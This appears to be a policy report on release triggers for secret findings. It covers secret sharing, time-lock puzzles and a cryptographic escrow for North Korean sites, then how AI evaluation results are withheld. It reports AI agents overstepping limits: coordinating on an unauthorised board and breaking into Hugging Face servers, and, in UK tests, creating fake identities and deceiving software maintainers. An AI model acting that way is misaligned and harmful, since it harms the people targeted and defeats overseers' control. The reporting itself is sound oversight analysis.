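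The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose any two of three trustees should be able to recover the secret number 7:

1. The holder picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0.
2. The holder works out the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, and keeps only the remainders after division by 11 (arithmetic "modulo 11"). These are 10, 2 and 5.
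3. The three trustees receive the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).
4. Later, the first two trustees combine their points. The height goes from 10 to 2 as x rises by one, so the slope is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

The first trustee knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). Exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 10, and all eleven are equally likely, so the trustee has learned nothing about the secret and more computing power would not help. Real systems use a huge prime number instead of 11, and a curve instead of a line if three or more trustees are needed to recover the secret.

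The trustees must now judge whether the release condition has been met, because the arithmetic cannot verify it. Any k of the n trustees can open the document at any time, and any n − k + 1 can block release by refusing. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a holder that appoints three loyal trustees can therefore still block release.

The choice of k and n balances the risk of losing the secret against the risk of leaking it. The next table uses invented probabilities. Each trustee has a 10 per cent chance of losing their share before the trigger fires and a 5 per cent chance of being willing to leak it, independently of the others.

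| Scheme | Trustees who can block release | Chance that lost shares prevent release | Chance that enough trustees would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trustee | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a version for release on a chosen date, in which the trustees store nothing for the holder. Each trustee publishes a locking key for every future day and releases the matching unlocking key when that day comes. The holder locks each share with a trustee's key for the chosen day. Daily keys for the next fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes.

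Trustees could do the same for events. An inspectorate might publish a locking key labelled "inspection of the northern plant complete" and release the unlocking key once the inspection is complete. It would not need to know who had sealed what with the key, so it would have less reason to lie about the event.

Trustees also cannot read the document they are guarding. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that the sealed message "could be junk", and nobody would find out until it was opened. The simplest precaution is to have an independent reader with the right clearance check the document, watch the holder encrypt it, and then sign its fingerprint.

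### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest and colleagues also proposed a seal that needs no trustee, because anyone can open it by doing a long enough calculation. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeats this on the result a set number of times. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding more computers does not speed up the calculation.

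The creator of the puzzle has a shortcut, because n is the product of two primes that only the creator knows. In a toy case with n = 7 × 11 = 77 and ten squarings starting from 2, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but the creator needs only the remainder of 1,024 after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. The creator uses the answer to hide a key and then destroys the primes.

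The best-known test of the idea began in 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule. According to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, it was to stay shut for 35 years unless someone solved Rivest's puzzle first, so it had both a trigger and a backstop date. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he designed the puzzle to last that long. A computer of the time could do about 3,000 squarings a second, and he forecast that computers would become about 65 times faster over the period. He therefore made the puzzle require roughly 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken nearly 850 years at the 1999 speed.

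Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. His calculation took three years and three months (Rivest, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, 2019). A second team, using specialised hardware, finished on 10 May after two months. Fabrot's computer therefore averaged about 260 times the 1999 speed, and the second team's hardware about 5,000 times. Rivest then set a new puzzle, which MIT CSAIL expected to last until at least 2034 (*Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, 2019).

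A time-lock puzzle enforces a rough delay, much like a date rule, and does not tie release to events. The delay begins only when someone starts computing, so a ten-year puzzle that nobody touches for five years opens after fifteen. Rivest and colleagues suggested that puzzles might work best for delays of under a month. Another drawback of using puzzles as a backstop for a dangerous finding is that whoever owns the fastest hardware reads the finding first and need not tell anyone.

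### Witness encryption

In *Witness Encryption and its Applications*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) proposed locking a document with a mathematical statement instead of a key. Anyone who has a proof of the statement, called a witness, can open the document, but nobody can open it if the statement is false. The person who seals the document need not know whether the statement is true.

With this method, a mathematical trigger needs no adjudicator. Suppose a government has a fast secret technique for factoring large numbers and wants to release it once somebody else can do the same. It could choose a published number that nobody has factored and seal the technique so that the number's prime factors open the file. This would enforce a narrow form of release on independent discovery. But the rival who made the discovery would be the first person able to open the file, and the public would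 see nothing until somebody published the factors.

For years, nobody had a general witness encryption scheme that was both practical and proved secure under well-studied assumptions, and attackers broke several candidates. In September 2026, *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (Hair and Sahai 2026) presented a scheme with a security proof in an idealised model. An OpenAI model had discovered the paper's main results. *Praxis* (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely 2026), published two months later, estimates that sealing one short key with the basic version of that scheme would take more than 10¹¹ gibibytes. Its own scheme needs 7.88 gibibytes, and a laptop can do the sealing in seconds. But it depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret random numbers from that setup could open every document sealed with it.

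Encryption still cannot respond directly to a physical event. Gwern, in *Time-lock encryption*, considers files that should open if somebody is killed, and finds it "hard to imagine how some abstract math could observe an assassination". But mathematics can check a digital signature, so a holder could seal a finding that opens with the IAEA's signature on a report that a certain inspection is complete. The agency would do its ordinary work without holding a key or knowing that the sealed finding existed. However, a mistaken or forged report with a valid signature would also open the file, and an agency under pressure could keep it shut by not signing. *Smart treaties* (2025) similarly argues that treaties carried out by computer code need a trusted third party to arbitrate.

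### An escrow for North Korea's weapons sites

American plans for disarming North Korea have called for it to begin by listing its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities. If the talks then collapsed, the United States would still have a list of targets. The same problem arose in 1946 and 1952, when one side wanted a full declaration early and the other feared giving it.

Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already proposed a cryptographic escrow for warhead numbers. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), extended the idea to weapons sites. North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time:

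1. The two sides lay a grid over the map, with points roughly a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points, of which perhaps 100 to 200 contain a site.
2. For each point, North Korea records what is there, or that nothing is, and commits to the record. Each site's record includes a random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors, which proves that it was not prepared before the inspectors chose theirs.
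3. North Korea hashes the commitments together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on. After 18 rounds one fingerprint remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
4. North Korea publishes only the final fingerprint, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

To open one site, North Korea reveals its record and 18 other fingerprints, one from each round. The inspectors recompute the final fingerprint and compare it with the published one. They learn nothing about any other point. A record can also have layers, so that North Korea reveals a site's type and status first, and reveals its warhead and missile counts and its uranium and plutonium stocks only before an inspection.

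Philippe and colleagues imagine using this during a freeze, in which North Korea stops producing weapons material and agrees not to move weapons between sites. Inspectors would visit each opened site, compare it with the record and tag what they found. Choosing the sites at random would give them more confidence, although North Korea might insist on starting with those already known. If, in an invented example, 15 of 150 declared sites had false records, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

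Omitted sites are much harder to find. If North Korea left out ten sites, inspectors who searched 1,000 random "empty" points would have about a 6 per cent chance of hitting one. The proposal relies instead on challenges. When American intelligence suspects a place, the United States gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens that point. Both sides can postpone the inspection if the site is on the list, but a special inspection follows if it is not.

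The advantage is that North Korea has to commit to its list before it learns which places the Americans suspect, so it cannot quietly add a plant after somebody photographs it. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would make a complete declaration the sensible choice. Their argument depends on how good North Korea thinks American intelligence is, and each challenge reveals a little more about what the Americans can see.

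The scheme therefore solves the problem of timing but does not ensure honesty, because a hash function can seal a false inventory as easily as a true one. Only inspectors and outside intelligence can tell the two apart. Despite the name, no third party holds a key to the escrow. Only North Korea could open each record, so it could stop at any stage. The United States would then know that North Korea had refused, but not what the remaining records contained.

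Later proposals are designed to reduce how much a state has to reveal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden record obeys a rule without revealing the record. A state could use these to show that its declared warheads were within treaty limits. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could limit its silo-based missiles without any treaty partner. Public random numbers would help select silos from a cryptographically protected declaration, and the state would expose those silos to satellites to show that they were empty. This would be better evidence than a tour of silos the state had picked itself, because the state would not control the selection.

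### How the seals fail

Trustees can combine their shares in private and read the document without leaving a trace. A government can also force them to do this. The table's assumption that they act independently is then wrong, because a government that can coerce one trustee in its own capital can usually coerce them all. Trustees in several countries would be harder to coerce, but few governments would entrust a weapons secret to people beyond their reach.

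Theft over a long period is easier to guard against. Shamir noted that the holder can issue new shares of the same secret from time to time, using a different line through the same starting height. A share stolen one year then can't be combined with one stolen ten years later to recover the secret, provided honest trustees have destroyed their old shares.

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, and according to heise online's *WTF*, a month of voting to fill seven positions had to be repeated. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that it had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. For the new election, the association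 decided to require only two of the three, accepting some risk of collusion to reduce the risk of loss. A government that seals its only copy of a finding may have no way to recover it if a key is lost.

The cryptography can also fail before the trigger fires. In 2017, researchers published the first pair of documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an old hash function. If a hash function is broken in this way, a dishonest holder could prepare two versions of a finding and decide later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays sound as long as one of them does, and making new commitments if doubts arise.

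Re-encrypting a finding does not protect it once the encrypted text is public, because adversaries can copy that text and wait until they can break it. Time-lock puzzles depend on the difficulty of factoring and Praxis depends on elliptic curves, and the discoveries that AI companies privately reported in late 2026 may weaken both. If somebody breaks the cipher, that is a misfire, because the codebreaker gets the finding first, whether or not the trigger condition has been met.

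Because Shamir's method uses no cipher that could be broken, a holder worried about advances in codebreaking over the next thirty years can divide the document itself among the trustees instead of encrypting it and dividing the key. Each trustee must then safely store a share as long as the document, which is a small burden for a finding of a few hundred pages.

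## What an AI capability evaluation reveals and who withholds it now

A cryptographic seal protects whatever the holder puts inside it, so the holder first has to decide what to seal. That is hard with an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, because one test produces several kinds of information and some are far more dangerous than others. In one such test, a model has to exploit a planted flaw in a practice computer to read a text file.

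| Layer of the evaluation | In the practice-computer test | What an attacker could gain | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The company tested the model in May | Almost nothing | The public, customers, legislators |
| The verdict | The model crossed the company's danger threshold | News that the attack is possible, and which model to use | Governments, customers, network defenders |
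| The score | It read the file in 31 of 100 attempts | A ranking of models | Researchers checking the verdict |
| The test questions | The practice computer and its flaw | Training material for another model | Other testers |
| The method of drawing out the ability | The prompts, tools and extra training that worked best | A recipe that may work on similar models | Other testers, auditors |
| The transcripts | Every step the model took | Working attacks, often with the questions and prompts included | Auditors, accident investigators |
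| The safeguards' weak points | A wording that gets past the model's filter | A way to misuse the model immediately | The developer, who can repair them |

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of these hazards in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They warned that a published result could encourage investment in new weapons or hacking programmes, and compared such a result to the news in the 1940s that an atomic bomb was possible. They also warned about test questions, elicitation techniques (methods of drawing out a model's abilities) and models that researchers train to be dangerous. But they wanted developers to consider reporting results to outsiders, because regulators and other companies cannot respond to dangers they do not know about.

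The comparison with the bomb fits an unreleased model best. Once a company sells access to a model, anyone with an account can start testing it, so keeping the evaluation result secret delays people less.

Results can also do harm even if no attacker sees them. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a company might learn from a rival's results that it was falling behind, and then rush to release its own model with less safety work. They suggested that developers tell each other only when a model passes a high danger threshold, and withhold the details until the model is released.

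Secrecy about whether a test took place is hard to defend on security grounds. American rules presume that even the date, place and approximate yield of a nuclear test are open. But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to say who has taken part in the government's AI reviews. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model.

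### What a verdict leaves out

Publishing only the verdict of an evaluation gives an attacker little, but readers cannot tell how good the evidence was. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in more than 20 per cent of attempts. The model succeeds in 3 of 20, or 15 per cent, and the company reports that it is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would score that low about 23 per cent of the time. If the result were 30 successes in 200 attempts, also 15 per cent, that chance would be less than one in a thousand. Readers therefore need the number of attempts as well as the verdict and the percentage, and that number would be almost useless to an attacker.

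The score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance, so earlier tests would have underestimated it. An outsider therefore needs to know about the elicitation method to judge whether a low score means the model is safe, but that method is also what a malicious user would most like to copy. A company could reduce this problem by withholding the method but describing the effort behind it, such as how many expert hours the testers spent and whether they switched off the safeguards.

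Transcripts can reveal behaviour that the score misses. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a huge mistake along the way.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over government secrecy, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research worked out from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report. The public could learn from the analysis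 what had gone wrong without reading every transcript.

Weaknesses in a model's safeguards resemble unpatched software flaws. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix its filter for every user at once, and details of the weakness then become much less dangerous. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies.

### Why harmless questions may stay secret

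Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons for withholding test questions. The first is that someone could train a model on dangerous questions to make it more dangerous. The second applies even to harmless questions. Developers train models on internet text, so a published test may end up in the training data, and later models may memorize the answers.

Suppose a model can solve 30 per cent of a 100-question test without having seen the answers. If it has memorised 40 of them, it will get those right plus about 18 of the other 60, for a score of about 58. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of ability, but would make it look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the test to pass an audit, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They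 suggest that testers keep some questions private and make sure these do not overlap too much with the training data.

This reason for secrecy applies only while the test is in use, but a question about making a weapon can stay dangerous for much longer.

### What companies publish and what they hold back

Before the American government's recent changes, evaluators routinely published their results and methods, even for cyberattacks, but often withheld the test questions. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes this practice in the center's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies usually report their findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. They withhold more when a finding would directly help an attacker. Anthropic, for example, announced how many software flaws Claude Mythos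 had found but withheld details of the unpatched ones.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, it found that companies often promise to act "as appropriate" or say that they "may consider" a step, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

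Outside testers provide a partial check. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get days with a model instead of weeks. The British government's testers and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers, and they often cannot verify the information they receive about it.

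Companies have some reason to limit this access. A tester who can retrain the model and examine its filters will learn how to get past them, and a leak could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage the risk with restricted accounts, activity logs and legal agreements. They also argue that deeper access would make testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

### The classified nuclear tests

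A private company cannot easily test whether its model can provide nuclear weapons secrets, because the company may not be allowed to know the right answers. Anthropic therefore asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test its Claude models. The agency's staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information from the models in a secure environment. Anthropic's account of the project does not include what they found.

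Anthropic could still use the agency's work. The agency listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, and deliberately kept the list at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones. The agency could not hand over its secrets to check the classifier, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts.

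The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. When Anthropic tried it on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A further check of several conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

This arrangement put a defence into use while keeping the dangerous findings secret. It helps outsiders much less in judging the models, because they can see how well the filter performed but not how much Claude could have told a bomb-maker without it. Anthropic states no date, event or review for releasing the findings. If they contain Restricted Data, the Energy Department would have to declassify them first.

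### Could a model's answer be secret from birth?

Some of a model's answers might also be Restricted Data. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, starts from the Atomic Energy Act's definition, which covers information about nuclear weapons regardless of who produces it. A correct bomb design could therefore be secret from the moment a model writes it, even if the model used only public sources.

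Their main precedent is a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. Howard Morland had used interviews and public information to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb worked. The government argued that the danger lay in putting the ideas together, and a judge temporarily banned publication. A language model also combines scattered facts and does it far faster than a journalist.

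Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model, or the part of it that holds a weapon design, might be secret if anyone can extract the design. If a company runs the model behind a reliable filter, perhaps only the model's answers would be secret. They add that companies that have publicly warned about nuclear risks may find it hard to claim they had no reason to expect harm.

The argument is plausible but untested. The *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case later in 1979 after a newspaper printed similar information. The Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary would also have to decide to classify nuclear information that a company generated on its own. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct it.

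If they are right about the law, then when a model is tested on nuclear weapon design, the better its answer, the fewer people may lawfully see the transcript. The company that needs to fix the model may not be among them. Publishing only the verdict would probably be less of a problem than publishing the transcript, but the government could still object that the verdict confirmed the design was correct.

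### How the American government's AI tests became secret

Until June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its findings. CAISI is a small unit of the Commerce Department and was the main federal testing body. Senator Budd (2026) praised its reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe products. The latest of those reports is from 1 May.

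On 2 June President Trump signed an order that created classified benchmarks for advanced AI. The order, which CNAS reprinted with comments, directs agencies to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period in an abandoned draft was 90 days.

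The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but sets no date, event or review for publishing them. If officials classify the assessments under the Obama administration's rules, each document should still carry a date or event for its release. But the ordinary limit of ten years is very long when AI companies release new models every few weeks or months.

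A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. The story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

The phrase "while agencies implement the order" is the closest thing to a release trigger in these events, and it shows why a trigger needs an adjudicator. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the benchmarks and the voluntary reviews. On 3 August an official announced that the rules for the reviews were complete. CAISI might have resumed publication then, but nobody had said who would declare the order implemented, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing. By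 then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

The administration also withheld the rules themselves, which it called a framework. The official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies invited to the White House heard what it contained, and some of the details reached the press. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covered closed models that were state-of-the-art and posed a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appeared to be exempt, including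 the Chinese ones that worried Washington most.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework in August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms on which companies took part, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the agencies had found:

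- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which they cited as the record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identified trusted partners.

The agencies withheld all 60 pages. They claimed that disclosing classified material could cause "grave damage" to national security, and also cited exemptions for confidential business information and internal advice. The claim about classified material is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Either that statement was wrong or officials classified at least part of the framework later. They should have marked any classified part with a date or event for release, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the index mentions none.

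The president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check the monitoring, and hires an outside auditor to check it again. The team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a common method of testing.

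On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board review by then. None of these deadlines requires anyone to publish what the auditors find.

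### Can hidden criteria earn trust?

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports officials' argument that parts of the testing process must stay secret because tests for national security purposes may contain classified information. In CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, Cairncross said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". A government that learns a month early what a model can break into has a chance to repair its own systems first. According to Semafor, the government may also learn about offensive abilities that it would want to keep private.

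There is also a reasonable case for hiding the names of trusted partners. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would also show spies where to look for it.

Critics reply that people have no reason to trust a test whose standards they cannot see. Semafor points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with the American road safety agency, which publishes its crash-test data. Smaller companies also complain that they may have to compete with models that the government has reviewed under rules they have never read.

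The two sides partly agree on secrecy. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, organised a letter in which 28 organisations accepted secrecy for some parts of the framework but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Officials' arguments are strongest for withholding test questions, methods and unrepaired weaknesses, which the lawsuit does not seek. They have given much weaker reasons for hiding who conducts a review, how long it lasts and how a company can challenge the result. Officials chose these rules, and an attacker could do little with them.

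It is harder to decide whether to disclose the danger threshold. Developers who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it, but if officials keep it secret, nobody outside can tell when they change it. Suppose a model must solve 50 test problems to count as a covered frontier model in June, and 60 by September. A new model that solves 55 in September would not be covered, and the public might conclude that it was less dangerous than the models covered in June. Sanders noted that classification gives officials more freedom to choose which models to cover and requires much more trust that they are choosing well.

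It is also possible that officials are hiding very little. Semafor suggested that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and the framework's undefined terms fit that explanation. Publication would expose such gaps, which would embarrass the government but might help it fill them.

### Britain, the European Union and California

Britain's AI Security Institute continued to publish while its American counterpart was silent. Nolan reported in August that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyberattack tests the month before. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, such as creating fake identities and deceiving the people who maintain software. It also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and turned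 off important safeguards. Without those details, readers could easily have misunderstood the number. But the institute decides for itself what to publish, so it could withhold its findings in the next case.

The European Union relies more on companies reporting to a regulator. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to publish summaries when needed to manage serious risks, but may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal business secrets. They keep documentation about each model for ten years after it goes on the market. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define the term, an omission that Charnock and colleagues criticize.

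California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

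| Regime | Who can see what the public cannot | Stated date, event or review for release |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Security agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None in the order, though classified documents should each carry a date or event |
| Halt to CAISI's publications | Government officials | While agencies implement the order, with nobody named to declare that they have finished |
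| US framework of August 2026 | The administration and participating companies | None |
| US accord of September 2026 | The company, its auditor and its board committee | None for findings |
| UK institute | The institute, and developers for their own models | None, as the institute chooses |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | None, but companies keep documentation for ten years |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | None, but the developer keeps the full text for five years |

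California's rule does more than the others to show outsiders that something has been redacted. It requires the developer to keep the full text for five years, but it does not require the developer to reconsider a redaction when the danger has passed. Once the five years are up, the developer may delete the text, so a redacted finding could disappear without anyone outside the company having read it.

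## Whether release triggers could govern AI evaluation findings

Hardly any current rule names an event that would end the secrecy of a dangerous AI evaluation finding. A release trigger could fill that gap if four premises are true:

1. A finding's danger ends, or falls sharply, with an event that someone can identify in advance.
2. Someone other than the holder can observe that event.
3. Release on the event does better than release on a date or at the holder's discretion.
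4. Something can bind the holder to release the finding.

If release triggers are used for AI evaluation findings, a company or government should specify the event that triggers release before it runs the evaluation, while it still doesn't know whether the result will embarrass it.

### Objections and replies

AI findings do not always become harmless at a particular moment. A method for drawing out a dangerous ability may also work on later models, so it can stay dangerous long after the company has retired the model it tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some risk assessment as a mutual interest but warns that ways of drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

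If a finding is divided into parts, triggers can govern the release of some of them, such as software flaws and test questions. For parts with no suitable triggering event, such as a recipe for a more contagious virus, the holder should use periodic review instead.

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the training start, and that the company alone decides when the work is ready. A release trigger worded "when our safeguards are adequate" would also leave the company to decide, with no outside check, when it had been met.

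But a company can give outsiders access. Staff of the evaluator METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed people there from August to October 2026, according to METR's summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. People with such access could confirm that a narrow condition had been met.

Project Zero stopped using patches to trigger disclosure partly because checking whether each flaw was fixed took too much time. Anyone with hundreds of findings could face the same problem, but an AI developer has far fewer dangerous evaluation results to track. To set a release date for one instead, the developer would have to forecast how fast the rest of the field will move.

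The model for triggers and dates shows how a trigger compares with a forecast release date for AI findings. Suppose a finding stays dangerous for six months on average, which is close to American developers' lead over Chinese ones (ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months). Suppose also that a month of early release does nine times as much harm as a month of needless secrecy. The best date is then 13.8 months away, and its expected harm is equal to that of 13.8 months of needless secrecy. By the same measure, a trigger that officials notice one month late does 1 month of harm if it works and 54 months if it misfires at the outset. The trigger is therefore better than the date unless it misfires more than about 24 per cent of the time.

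If the danger actually lasts twelve months on average, the loss from the 13.8-month release date rises to about 40, while the loss from a working trigger stays at 1. Discretion is harder to model, but CAISI's temporary halt to publication had lasted five months by November 2026.

**Binding the holder.** Companies can abandon voluntary promises. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including that a new version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

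Law can make release triggers more binding on companies. California can already fine a large developer that violates its own published framework, and a violation would be easier to prove if the framework named a specific event for release instead of promising to act "as appropriate". A company could also give shares of a decryption key to trustees. Nothing comparable binds a national government, which can classify a finding and extend the classification later. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, especially in the United States, where security agencies now control the main federal tests.

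### Existing proposals

The idea of withholding AI findings until safety measures exist dates back to at least 2018. Later proposals focus more on who should be told about a finding in the meantime.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts the way software researchers handle flaws. Anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability reports it to a government coordinator, who passes important reports to the agencies and companies that can prepare a defence, giving them as much time as possible before the public learns of it. In one of the proposal's two hypothetical scenarios, testers find before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers then use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. The proposal's summary does not specify an event or date that ends the delay before public disclosure, so a cautious coordinator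 could extend it for years.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, comes closer to a release trigger. Researchers who want to withhold something would have to convene a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. Its members would complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
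- how plausible the harm is and how bad it could be;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
- which of four levels of disclosure applies, from full publication to delayed release;
- a date or condition for considering broader release.

A proposed restriction can be refused if a required part is missing, so an indefinite restriction should not be approved. A public log would list the kinds of material the committee had withheld, when it would reconsider each restriction, and who had signed it. People could contest a restriction, including one still in place after its re-evaluation date. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it.

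Navaie's condition is weaker than a release trigger because it only requires the committee to reconsider. Material at the delayed-release level comes out after "risks reduce or mitigations exist", and two honest committees could disagree for a long time about whether that had happened. Navaie tested the code's scoring on eight published papers, but did not test how committees would behave when a company wanted to keep a secret. The public log is still a considerable improvement on current practice, because outsiders could see that a date had passed and ask why.

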